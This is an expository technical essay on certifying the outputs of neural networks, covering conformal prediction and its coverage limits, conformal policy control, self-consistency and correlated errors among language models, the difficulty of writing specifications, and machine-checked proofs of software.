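Cao and colleagues' monitor limits how often false alarms occur over many runs, but gives no guarantee about a single run. *Conformal prediction* gives a similar statistical guarantee for predictions. It uses a network's errors on past cases with known answers to attach a range to each new prediction, so that the range contains the true answer at a chosen rate. It doesn't need a governing equation, a dynamics model or access to the network's weights.

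### From 19 past errors to a range

Suppose a network predicts by how many mmHg a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. No equation defines the right answer, but a clinic can measure it later. *Split conformal prediction*, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe as the version people use most in practice, needs some patients with known outcomes whom the network did not see in training. These patients form the calibration set. With 19 of them and a target of 90 per cent, the steps are:

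1. Compute a *score* for each calibration patient, here the size of the network's error.
2. Sort the 19 scores.
3. Take the 18th smallest and call it q. In general, the rank is the target rate times one more than the number of scores, rounded up. Here that is 0.9 · 20 = 18.
4. For a new patient, report the network's prediction plus or minus q.

If q is 7 mmHg and the network predicts a fall of 12, the range is 5 to 19.

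The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the 19 calibration patients and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This is true, for example, if all 20 are independent random draws from the same population. If no two scores are equal, the new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The range misses the true answer only if the new score is above the 18th smallest calibration score, and so ranks 19th or 20th. This has probability 2/20, or 10 per cent. Ties can only make a miss less likely.

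The argument does not depend on how the network works. A less accurate network has larger errors on the calibration patients, so it gets wider ranges with the same coverage. If there are too few calibration patients, the range becomes infinite. With eight patients, for example, the required rank is 0.9 · 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight scores.

The score can be almost anything. For a classifier, it could be one minus the probability the network gives to a label, and the output is then the set of all labels whose score is at most q. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a poor one leads to very large sets. A program can compute a residual for the case at hand, but it can compute these scores only for past cases, because they require the true answer.

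### What the 90 per cent refers to

The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new patients. One particular set of 19 patients may be unlucky. If the patients are independent draws, the range covers less than 80 per cent of future patients whenever at least 18 of the 19 scores fall below the 80th percentile of all patients' scores. The probability of this is

19 · 0.8¹⁸ · 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.08.

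A larger calibration set reduces this risk. With 999 patients, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about one percentage point. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several methods that control coverage for the specific calibration set used, but their guarantees still average over new cases.

That average over new cases is harder to remove. The proof establishes *marginal coverage*, a success rate that holds on average over random inputs. *Conditional coverage* would require a success rate of at least 90 per cent for each input separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they are right often enough for older ones. If 5 per cent of patients are under 25, covering about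 94.7 per cent of the others is enough to reach 90 per cent overall.

### Why no method covers every input

For inputs that vary continuously, conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions. Any method that guarantees 90 per cent coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce ranges of infinite expected length, even for well-behaved data. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

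Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. They take any input x and any answer y, however absurd, and alter the population so that one patient in a million has exactly this input and answer. The probability that a patient has exactly the input x was zero in the original population, so every patient with this input in the altered one has the answer y. The method's range at x must therefore contain y with a probability of at least 90 per cent. But a sample of 1,000 patients includes an added patient with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. The method almost always receives the same data as it would from the original population, so its range at x must contain y at least 89.9 per cent of the time in the original population too. Making the added group rarer brings this figure as close to 90 per cent as one likes. Since y could be any number, the range at x must contain each number with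 a probability of at least 90 per cent.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee than coverage for each input. It would have to cover at least a fraction 1 − α of every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. If α and δ are both 0.1, the ranges must be right for at least 90 per cent of the patients in any group that contains at least a tenth of all patients.

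There is a crude way to achieve this, which is to ask for 99 per cent marginal coverage. If the ranges miss only 1 per cent of all patients, then even if all the misses fall in one group of 10 per cent, they make up a tenth of that group. The theorem shows that no method can do essentially better. For every population with continuously distributed inputs,

average length ≥ the smallest value, for c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

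L(p) is the shortest average length of ranges that cover a fraction p of the population, if the population is known exactly. Setting c = 1 gives L(0.99), the length of the crude solution. Smaller values of c correspond to methods that sometimes, at random, return an empty range.

Raising marginal coverage from 90 to 99 per cent makes the ranges longer, by an amount that depends on how often large errors occur. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, the ranges have to be 57 per cent longer. If the probability of an error larger than t falls only like 1/t, they have to be about ten times as long. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 99 calibration patients to produce a 99 per cent range.

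The theorem holds because the data cannot show where the misses fall. Suppose the ranges miss 2 per cent of patients. Those patients might all belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, in which case coverage in that group would be only 80 per cent. With continuous inputs, membership of the group can depend on the last decimals of a patient's measurements, so no finite sample can rule out such a group. A proven limit on the residual's slope could close the gaps between collocation points. Here, one would have to assume that the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, and even then the results that Barber and colleagues cite give conditional coverage only in the limit of large samples.

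### Coverage for groups chosen in advance

Coverage can be guaranteed for groups if someone defines the groups before looking at the calibration scores. The simplest method divides the inputs into separate groups, such as age bands, and calibrates each one separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives every group 90 per cent coverage, though still only on average within the group. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite range and many more for a stable one.

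A patient may care more about coverage among people who resemble them than within a fixed age band. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider every *ball* of inputs (all inputs within some distance of a centre) that contains at least a fraction δ of the population. Their method computes a q for each ball with enough calibration cases and gives a new patient the largest q of any ball containing them. This guarantees coverage in every such ball, but the search over balls may take too much computation.

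It also works well only when there are many more examples than input variables. If there are at least 2n + 1 variables for n examples, covering all balls is as hard as covering all groups, at least for methods whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data. For small colour images with 3,072 input values, 1,535 or fewer examples therefore give no gain over the crude solution. This worst-case result assumes nothing about what images look like.

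Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow the groups to overlap, so that one patient can count as a woman, as a smoker and as over 60. The threshold becomes a sum of adjustable amounts, one for each group the patient belongs to. A version that uses some randomness covers each group at exactly the target rate. Without the randomness, coverage is never too low, and it exceeds the target by at most

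number of groups / ((n + 1) · share of the population in the group).

With 20 groups and 9,999 calibration cases, the excess coverage for a group that makes up 10 per cent of cases is at most 2 percentage points. With 999 calibration cases the limit is 20 points, which allows coverage of 100 per cent and so does not limit how wide the ranges can be.

### When new cases differ from old ones

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. When they do not, coverage can collapse completely, as it did in all 14 tests outside the training range in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*.

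*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for one type of change, *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. For example, a clinic may start to see more elderly patients, while elderly patients still respond to the drug as they did before. The method weights each calibration case by the ratio of its input's frequency in the new population to its frequency in the old. The program then picks the smallest q for which the scores up to q carry at least 90 per cent of the total weight. The total includes the new patient's weight, which the method assigns to an infinite score.

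Suppose the five largest of the 19 scores in the earlier example belong to elderly patients, who have weight 3, while other patients have weight 1. If the new patient is also elderly, the total weight is 14 + 15 + 3 = 32, and the required 90 per cent is 28.8. The 18 smallest scores have a combined weight of only 26, so q is now the 19th score instead of the 18th. If elderly patients have weight 4, the total is 38 and the requirement is 34.2, but all 19 scores together have a weight of only 34. The range is then infinite, because the calibration set contains too few patients like the new one.

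According to Gibbs and colleagues, earlier methods get the weights by assuming a single shift, which the user either knows in advance or estimates from new inputs without answers. Their method covers a family of shifts, but the user must specify the family beforehand. Neither approach helps if the drug starts to work differently, because that changes the relation between inputs and answers.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, takes another approach for predictions that arrive in sequence. It makes no assumption about how the data change, but the program must learn the true answer after each prediction. It adjusts the miss rate a it aims for at every step:

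new a = old a + γ · (0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last range missed the answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T predictions, a has changed by γ · (0.1T − number of misses), so

number of misses = 0.1T + (first a − last a)/γ.

When the value of a is zero or below, the range is infinite and cannot miss, so a rises again. It therefore never falls below −0.009. If a starts at 0.1, the last term is at most 0.109/0.01 = 10.9, so there are at most 110 misses in 1,000 predictions, even if an adversary chooses the data.

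But this guarantee holds only over the long run. A method that gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time would also miss 10 per cent of the time. The rule also widens the range only after a miss. From the starting value, 12 predictions in a row can go wrong before the range becomes infinite, which may be acceptable for forecasting electricity demand but hardly for estimating the distance to a pedestrian.

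### A policy changes its own data

A policy can itself cause a shift. Suppose a laboratory uses a cautious policy to propose molecules, mostly routine designs, and calibrates a safety margin on the resulting data. If the margin seems to justify a bolder policy and the laboratory switches to one, the margin no longer fits, because it was calibrated on routine designs.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the program being able to compute this shift. The world's response to an action is unknown, but the program can compute the probability that each policy would choose that action. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the weight for each past action.

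It would still be a mistake to estimate the risk of many candidate policies and deploy the boldest one that looks safe, because this favours candidates whose risk the data happen to underestimate. Conformal policy control instead moves step by step from the safe policy towards the optimised one. An intermediate policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

min(optimised probability, β · safe probability).

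A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the optimised one. The program raises β from its lowest value and stops before the first value at which the estimated risk exceeds the target. The estimate includes one imaginary extra case with the largest possible weight and loss.

Suppose the safe policy proposes bold designs 10 per cent of the time and the optimised policy 80 per cent. Bold designs fail 30 per cent of the time, and routine ones never do. The laboratory accepts a failure rate of 15 per cent. It has data on 200 designs from the safe policy, of which 20 were bold and 6 failed.

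| β | Bold designs | True failure rate | Estimate with the extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe policy) | 10% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| 1.56 | 44% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| 8 (optimised policy) | 80% | 24.0% | 26.9% |

The program stops at β = 1.56. With more data, the extra case would matter less and the program could come closer to β = 2.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the resulting policy is at most

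α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where α is the target, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures by what fraction the chosen β changes, on average, when one calibration case is replaced by another. With α = 0.15, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.167. The theorem requires a starting policy whose risk really is within the target. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation after several rounds because they involve every possible ordering of the data. The experiments approximate them, so they test a method slightly different from the one in the proof.

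The guarantee is marginal, as Prinster and colleagues point out. A laboratory can use it to judge whether a policy is acceptable across all its cases, but it is much less informative about any particular action. It also assumes that the distribution of situations in which the policy acts stays the same, which is a serious restriction for a robot, whose own actions shape the situations it meets. One could treat a whole run as a single action, but the probability ratios between the new and old policies then multiply across the run. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 actions, the run gets a weight of about 9,100, and a few past runs dominate the estimate.

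### Two tests of policy control

In one group of experiments, Prinster and colleagues used tables of measurements, including a dataset on the kinematics of a robot arm. A learning algorithm repeatedly chose which records to train on, favouring those for which its model's predictions were most uncertain. Some records were off limits under an artificial rule based on correlations in the data, and the target was for at most 20 per cent of choices to break that rule. The measured rate stayed at this target while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases below that of an algorithm without the restriction. The experiment tested the statistical method without moving a robot, so it provides no evidence about safe motion.

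In another experiment, the policy was a language model with 14 million parameters that proposed sequences of 32 symbols. A test function that imitates the design of biological molecules scored them. The share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80 per cent without control, but followed the chosen target when control was applied. Targets above 60 per cent gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the policy wasted fewer trials on invalid ones. A failure rate of 60 per cent is tolerable when each failure wastes only one trial, but this finding does not carry over to settings where failures do harm.

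### False claims in medical answers

Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method on existing answers to medical questions by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a larger but now old language model. Another model had split the answers into individual claims, each with a confidence score and a label showing whether it agreed with a reference answer. The method deletes every claim whose confidence is below a threshold, to try to keep the average share of false claims among the rest below a target.

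The standard method for this, *conformal risk control*, extends conformal prediction from misses to other losses, but it assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. A stricter threshold can increase the share of false claims among those kept. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true ones with 0.8 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all three, and a third of them are false. At 0.75 the share is a half, and at 0.85 only the false claim is left. The new method therefore starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it only while the estimated loss stays within the target.

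Prinster and colleagues guarantee that the average share of false claims is at most α + Kε, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the threshold and ε limits how much the threshold depends on a single calibration case. The share of false claims in one answer jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's confidence, so no finite K exists unless one smooths the jumps. In experiments, the share of false claims, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, stayed at or below every target tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two existing alternatives.

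The guarantee holds on average across questions, whereas BEAVER's bounds apply to one given prompt. A patient who asks about a rare disease could still receive an answer in which every remaining claim is false.

### A residual as the score

If a governing equation is available, its residual can serve as the conformal score. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) do this for neural operators in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*. They run the network on a sample of inputs, compute the residual of each prediction with finite differences on the grid, and take a quantile of the residuals' sizes. This needs no solved examples, because the exact solution has a residual of zero. If the range of inputs changes, one can recalibrate by running the network on new inputs, which is much faster than running a conventional solver.

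They offer two versions. One calibrates each grid cell separately, so the residual in any given cell has a 90 per cent chance of falling within its range. In a prediction with 10,000 cells, about 1,000 residuals would fall outside their ranges on average. The joint version covers all the cells of a prediction at once and needs wider ranges. In tests on waves, fluid flow and magnetised plasma, the measured coverage was close to the target for new inputs from the same range as the calibration inputs. They also applied the method to a network that predicts the plasma in a fusion reactor about a million times faster than a conventional solver. The residual was large in roughly the same places as the error.

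The result bounds the residual, not the error, a limitation that Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge. Converting it to an error bound would require a stability constant. On the heated rod of length 1, for example, if 90 per cent of predictions had a residual of at most 0.08 everywhere and exact values at both ends, then 90 per cent would have an error of at most 0.01. But the method measures residuals only at grid points and mostly leaves out the initial and boundary conditions. Without those conditions, a network that always outputs zero has zero residual for the wave equation, whatever wave it was supposed to predict.

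A program can compute the residual of a new prediction directly, without calibration. Calibration adds a forecast of how large the residuals of future predictions will be, and a threshold for rejecting unusual ones. But the threshold depends on the network, so if a badly trained network has large residuals on all inputs, its calibrated range is wide and nine out of ten of its predictions still pass.

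## The argument that a missing equation rules certificates out

All the methods so far that bound the error of a single output use a governing equation, a dynamics model or a written specification. Conformal prediction doesn't need any of these, but its guarantee is only an average over many cases. This suggests a general argument:

1. An error certificate needs a quantity that a program can compute from the output without the true answer.
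2. That quantity must come from a condition that defines the right answer.
3. A proven inequality must lead from the quantity to the size of the error.
4. Most of what people use neural networks for, such as reading a scan, answering a question or following an instruction, has no such condition.

The outputs of most networks therefore cannot carry an error certificate of the numerical kind.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. In support of the last premise, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is hard to write down what makes a picture show a dog, and adds that "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore". This claim is plausible for pictures but not in general. The heat equation is easy to write down, and people still train networks to solve it, because checking a solution takes less work than finding one.

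The number of possible answers explains the difference. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", a program that can check a label can also find the right one by trying both. There are far too many possible temperature fields to try them all, so a checker can't replace the solver.

### Six tasks

| Task | Condition that defines the right answer | Measure of error | Proven step to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
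| Sorting a list | Yes | Distance of items from their places | Yes |
| Formal mathematical proof | Yes | Valid or invalid | Not needed |
| Chess move | Yes, but usually too large to evaluate | Change in the game's result | Only with the rest of the game |
| Translation | No | Human judgement | No |
| X-ray diagnosis | Not one that a program can evaluate | Right or wrong | No |
| Booking travel | For part of the request | For that part | For that part |

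A sorted list has the same items as the input, in increasing order. If no items repeat, the number of pairs in the wrong order can serve as a residual. An item is out of place by at most the number of wrong pairs it belongs to. Each pair contains two items, so the total distance of all items from their places is at most twice the number of wrong pairs. For example, the list 2, 3, 4, 1 has three wrong pairs and a total distance of 6. Counting only neighbours in the wrong order would not work as well, because the list 2, 3, …, 1000, 1 has one such pair although every item is in the wrong place.

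Each step of a proof in a formal language must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which a program can check. If even one step in 1,000 is wrong, the theorem may still be true or it may be false, so the proof certifies the theorem only if every step is correct.

In chess, an equation much like the Bellman equation gives the value of a position (win, draw or loss) as the best value that any legal move leads to. To check a move, though, a program needs the values of the positions that follow, and these depend on the rest of the game. A program can certify a forced mate in three by listing a winning reply to every defence, which takes about 900 lines of play if there are 30 defences each time. For most opening moves, nobody can compute such a certificate, even though the equation exists.

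A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, and no formula separates them from the bad ones. Translating the result back and comparing it with the original can miss errors. For example, the German word *Gift* means "poison", but a system that translates it as "gift" and then back as *Gift* reproduces the original perfectly.

When a network diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, its error is easy to define because the patient either has pneumonia or does not. But a program that has only the X-ray cannot determine which is true, since different diseases can produce very similar images. Further tests may settle the question, but usually after the network has given its answer.

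Once someone has written down the requested dates, airports and price as constraints, a program can check a flight booking against them. It can't determine from those constraints whether the traveller would mind a six-hour stopover, or whether "Sydney" meant the city in Australia or the town in Nova Scotia.

A well-defined answer does not guarantee a certificate, even in simple arithmetic. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, with dose rates a₁ and a₂, in the shortest total time. The best plan uses only the faster treatment, and if the rates are equal, every split is equally good. Suppose a program can read as many digits of each rate as it asks for. If the rates are equal, no finite number of digits can rule out that the second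 is slightly faster, so the program can never confirm that a plan using only the first treatment is optimal.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that for some collections of such problems, detecting a wrong answer is strictly harder than solving the problem. A system that accepts every equivalent description of these problems and is never wrong must sometimes answer "I don't know". The difficulty arises because, when the rates are nearly equal, a tiny change in one rate moves the whole dose in the best plan from one treatment to the other. The difficulty disappears if the error is measured in minutes of treatment instead, because both plans take almost the same time.

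### Objections

**Labelled data.** Conformal prediction avoids the first premise by using the true answers to past cases, but its guarantee holds only on average. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that labels of the right kind are essential in a simplified setting. A detector sees an endless list of true statements, can query the language model, and must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces false ones. This is exactly as hard as learning the set of true statements from true examples alone, which is typically impossible.

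A small example shows why. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit. The model produces every number. A detector given 1 to 1,000 as true examples cannot determine whether the limit is 1,000 or there is no limit, and another thousand true examples would not help. A single number labelled false would show that there is a limit. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with labelled false statements as well as true ones, detection is possible for any countable collection of candidate truths. But the detector only has to be right eventually, and its verdict concerns the model as a whole, so the result does not bound the error of one answer.

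Some properties are themselves the goal. If the requirement is that a reply contains no private e-mail address, a violation is itself the error, so no inequality has to connect the two. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have requirements of this type. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the engineers who designed the software formulated nine properties, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

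This objection is valid, but such properties usually cover only a small part of what makes an output correct. For example, a network that always advised a hard right turn would satisfy the property about approaching aircraft. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that research on verifying learned models has focused on a narrow class of properties, mostly local robustness.

**Tasks with a checkable part.** *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a system that checks whether an answer meets a stated specification, but does not attempt to check the answer against the world. The system splits an answer into claims, returns the most valuable set of claims that passes the checks, and records any it dropped. In one illustration, a medical tool reports 95 per cent support for a recommendation, although the drug's label directly contradicts one of the claims, about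 the patient's kidney function. A score that counts only support would miss the contradiction.

In a test on a public question-answering dataset, Koomullil's check caught every planted contradiction and had a false-block rate of 6.4 per cent. The guarantee depends on language models to split the answer into claims and judge whether the sources support them. The system also cannot catch a false claim that the model repeats consistently and that corrupted sources support.

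A similar check could stop the travel agent from paying more than the user's limit. Koomullil tested formal conditions on an agent's file operations. The conditions blocked 67 per cent of planted unsafe actions, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent. The actions that got past the formal conditions did so because the conditions did not cover them.

The argument therefore rules out a sound and informative bound on the whole error of a single diagnosis or translation, unless someone finds a condition that a program can evaluate. It leaves open both average guarantees and certificates for the parts of a task that someone has specified.

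### Agreement as a residual

We can measure how often any language model's answers to the same question agree without knowing the true answer. *Self-consistency* means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Disagreement among the answers resembles a residual, but it compares the model only with itself, as a mesh study does with a solver, so it can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently.

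Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of samples on 77 per cent of the questions. That answer was wrong on 48 per cent of those questions. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the share of wrong answers among such questions was 28 per cent. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a lower error rate does not make the remaining mistakes easier to detect.

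Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons. On GPQA, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. But disagreement between answers became a weaker sign of the errors that remained.

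*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all of 15 samples. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, whereas errors that vary between samples did. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector that measures disagreement ranked a randomly chosen varying error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer 88 per cent of the time. For repeated errors this fell to 46 per cent, which is below chance.

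Asking a different model catches fewer errors than it would if models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87 per cent for models that failed the same legal question. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

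The overlap can be much smaller when models write their own answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model therefore provides useful evidence, and adding its internal signals improved their detector, but it provides no guarantee. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model got the same 17 (5.2 per cent) wrong, so no vote among them can give the right answer to those problems.

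*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves what agreement can establish without labels. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing which claim is false.

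Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept both claims in 6 of them, so they share at least 6 errors. In another 80 pairs, both accept the same single claim and reject the other. Their answers would be the same whether the accepted claim was true in all 80 pairs or false in all 80. If there is no claim that both models accept in the remaining 14 pairs, we can conclude from the answers alone only that the models share between 6 and 86 errors.

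Contradictions thus give only a lower bound on the error, whereas an error certificate needs an upper bound. A lower bound can show that the models are unreliable but never that they are right. In experiments with 15 open-weight models on three datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The lower bound from contradictions was only 2 to 11 per cent.

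### One word can reverse the right answer

The stability constant of a linear system limits how different the solutions of nearby problems can be. For requests in words, the nearest problems might be those that differ by one word. "Can I take this drug if I am pregnant?" and "Can I take this drug if I am not pregnant?" are one word apart, but the right answers may be "no" and "yes". An answer that is exactly right for one request can therefore be completely wrong for another that differs by one word, so a stability constant that covers all one-word changes would allow the largest possible error.

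Proving that the model itself is stable does not help. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a counterpart of the Lipschitz constant for text, the largest shift in the model's output probabilities under the smallest allowed edit. Suppose a one-word edit can change the probability of answering "yes" by at most L. If the right answer is "yes" for one request and "no" for the other, the two probabilities of error satisfy

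error on the first + error on the second ≥ 1 − L.

A small constant L would guarantee mistakes here. With L = 0.1, a model that correctly answers "yes" to the first request with probability 0.95 must wrongly answer "yes" to the second with probability at least 0.85.

A useful constant would have to cover only the edits that leave the right answer unchanged. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that whether an edit preserves meaning is "a property of the perturbation, not the model". Someone therefore has to know which edits change the right answer, and for an open question that is part of knowing the answer.

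Test designers can choose the edits by hand. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses three sets of questions reworded slightly without changing the answer, and a fourth set that negates the question. *NumPert* (2025) changes numbers in true claims to make them false, and a model fails if it still answers "true". Models also change answers that should stay the same. In the tests of *perturber* (2026), even a doubled space could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Swapping easily confused words altered about fifty answers from each model but barely changed overall accuracy, because it corrected some answers and spoiled others.

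One could instead measure the distance between requests by meaning, using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a text. Koomullil tested whether edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than edits that preserve it. They did in 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs, but in only 20 to 30 per cent of short queries designed to be difficult. The test also covers only a declared list of edits, so it doesn't measure the effect of other rewordings.

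### Requirements are hard to write even for machines

The laws of nature that govern a physical machine are known, but someone still has to write down what the machine should do. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe this difficulty at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where researchers are exploring neural networks for tasks such as regulating cooling towers and steering particle beams.

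They give two simple requirements as examples, that a temperature should stabilise around 30 °C and that it must never go above 60 °C. The second is almost a formula already. The first leaves open how close the temperature must stay, how soon it must get there, and from which starting conditions, so we can't tell whether a controller that takes a day to settle at 32 °C complies.

The people who have to answer these questions also use different terms. Control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, safety engineers in terms of risks and standards, and verification specialists in terms of formal logic. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow, taken from recent standards, in which a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a verification specialist encodes it for a tool. They report that this often takes several rounds.

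The encoding can look quite different from the requirement. Engineers working on a cooling tower wanted to show that its fan can reach a certain range of speeds. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, but this requirement needs only one input that produces a speed in the range. The engineers therefore had the verifier try to prove the opposite, that the speed always stays outside the range. A counterexample would show that the fan can reach it.

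Images are also hard to specify. A specification should cover only the inputs the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs, so people use small regions around the training examples instead. The robustness requirement for even one image takes a couple of thousand lines in the standard specification language, although it is a single line of mathematics.

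A precise requirement may still be impossible to check directly while the system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a monitor for a self-driving car often needs machine learning itself to perceive other vehicles. A rule to stay at least two metres from them is easy to check once their positions are known. But if the network supplying those positions overlooks a cyclist, the monitor will find no violation even if the car is too close.

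## What can take the equation's place

For cases where no equation defines the right answer, researchers have proposed checking the output against a written specification, a model of the world, an older network that people already trust, or a set of theories about how harm could arise. Each supports a proof, but the proof is only as reliable as the reference it uses.

| Substitute | What a program computes | What follows | What people must trust |
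|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether a proof passes a checker | The output meets the specification | The specification and the checker |
| World model | Whether a plan's proof passes, and whether observations still fit the model | The plan is safe in the model, perhaps with a stated probability | The model, the safety rules and the checker |
| Older network | A limit on how far the new prediction departs from the old one | The new prediction is at most slightly worse | The old network and the calculation of the limit |
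| Set of theories | The probability of harm under each plausible theory | An upper limit on the true probability | That the set contains the truth |

### Programs that come with a proof

Some software requirements are easy to write down, such as that a program must never crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library unusual data to see whether it crashes. Claude wrote proofs that no input within a size limit can crash these tests, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. In the terms of certifying algorithms, Claude was the untrusted solver, each proof was a witness and the kernel was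 the checker. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs cover 239 test programs and every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The guarantee does not apply to a real machine that behaves differently from the model. Not crashing is also a narrow property, which a decompression program would satisfy even if it returned an empty file for every archive.

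Most desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a whole Linux process running an x86 program, which Leip believes is the first such proof published. With a proof about the machine code, nobody needs to trust the compiler that produced the code.

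A proof about a translation of the code is weaker. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 restate a software kit in formal languages, mainly Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. But they point out that such a run does not show that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. For example, the translation might let numbers grow without limit, while the real program wraps around to a negative number after 2,147,483,647. The program can then fail even though the proof is valid.

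Once a library has such a proof, it needs no checking while it runs. But a coding agent's output is a program, so a proof delivered with the program certifies that one output. The certificate either passes or fails, and does not measure how wrong a failing program is.

### Models trained to prove their answers

A network can also learn to produce the proof along with the answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a small language model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and then prove to a checker that the answer is right. The checker is written by hand and does not change during training.

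To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the model also outputs the numbers −1 and 3. The checker tests that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that

−1 · 84 + 3 · 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A wrong answer never passes this check. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30. 3 divides both numbers, but it fails because whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 always add up to a multiple of 6, never to 3.

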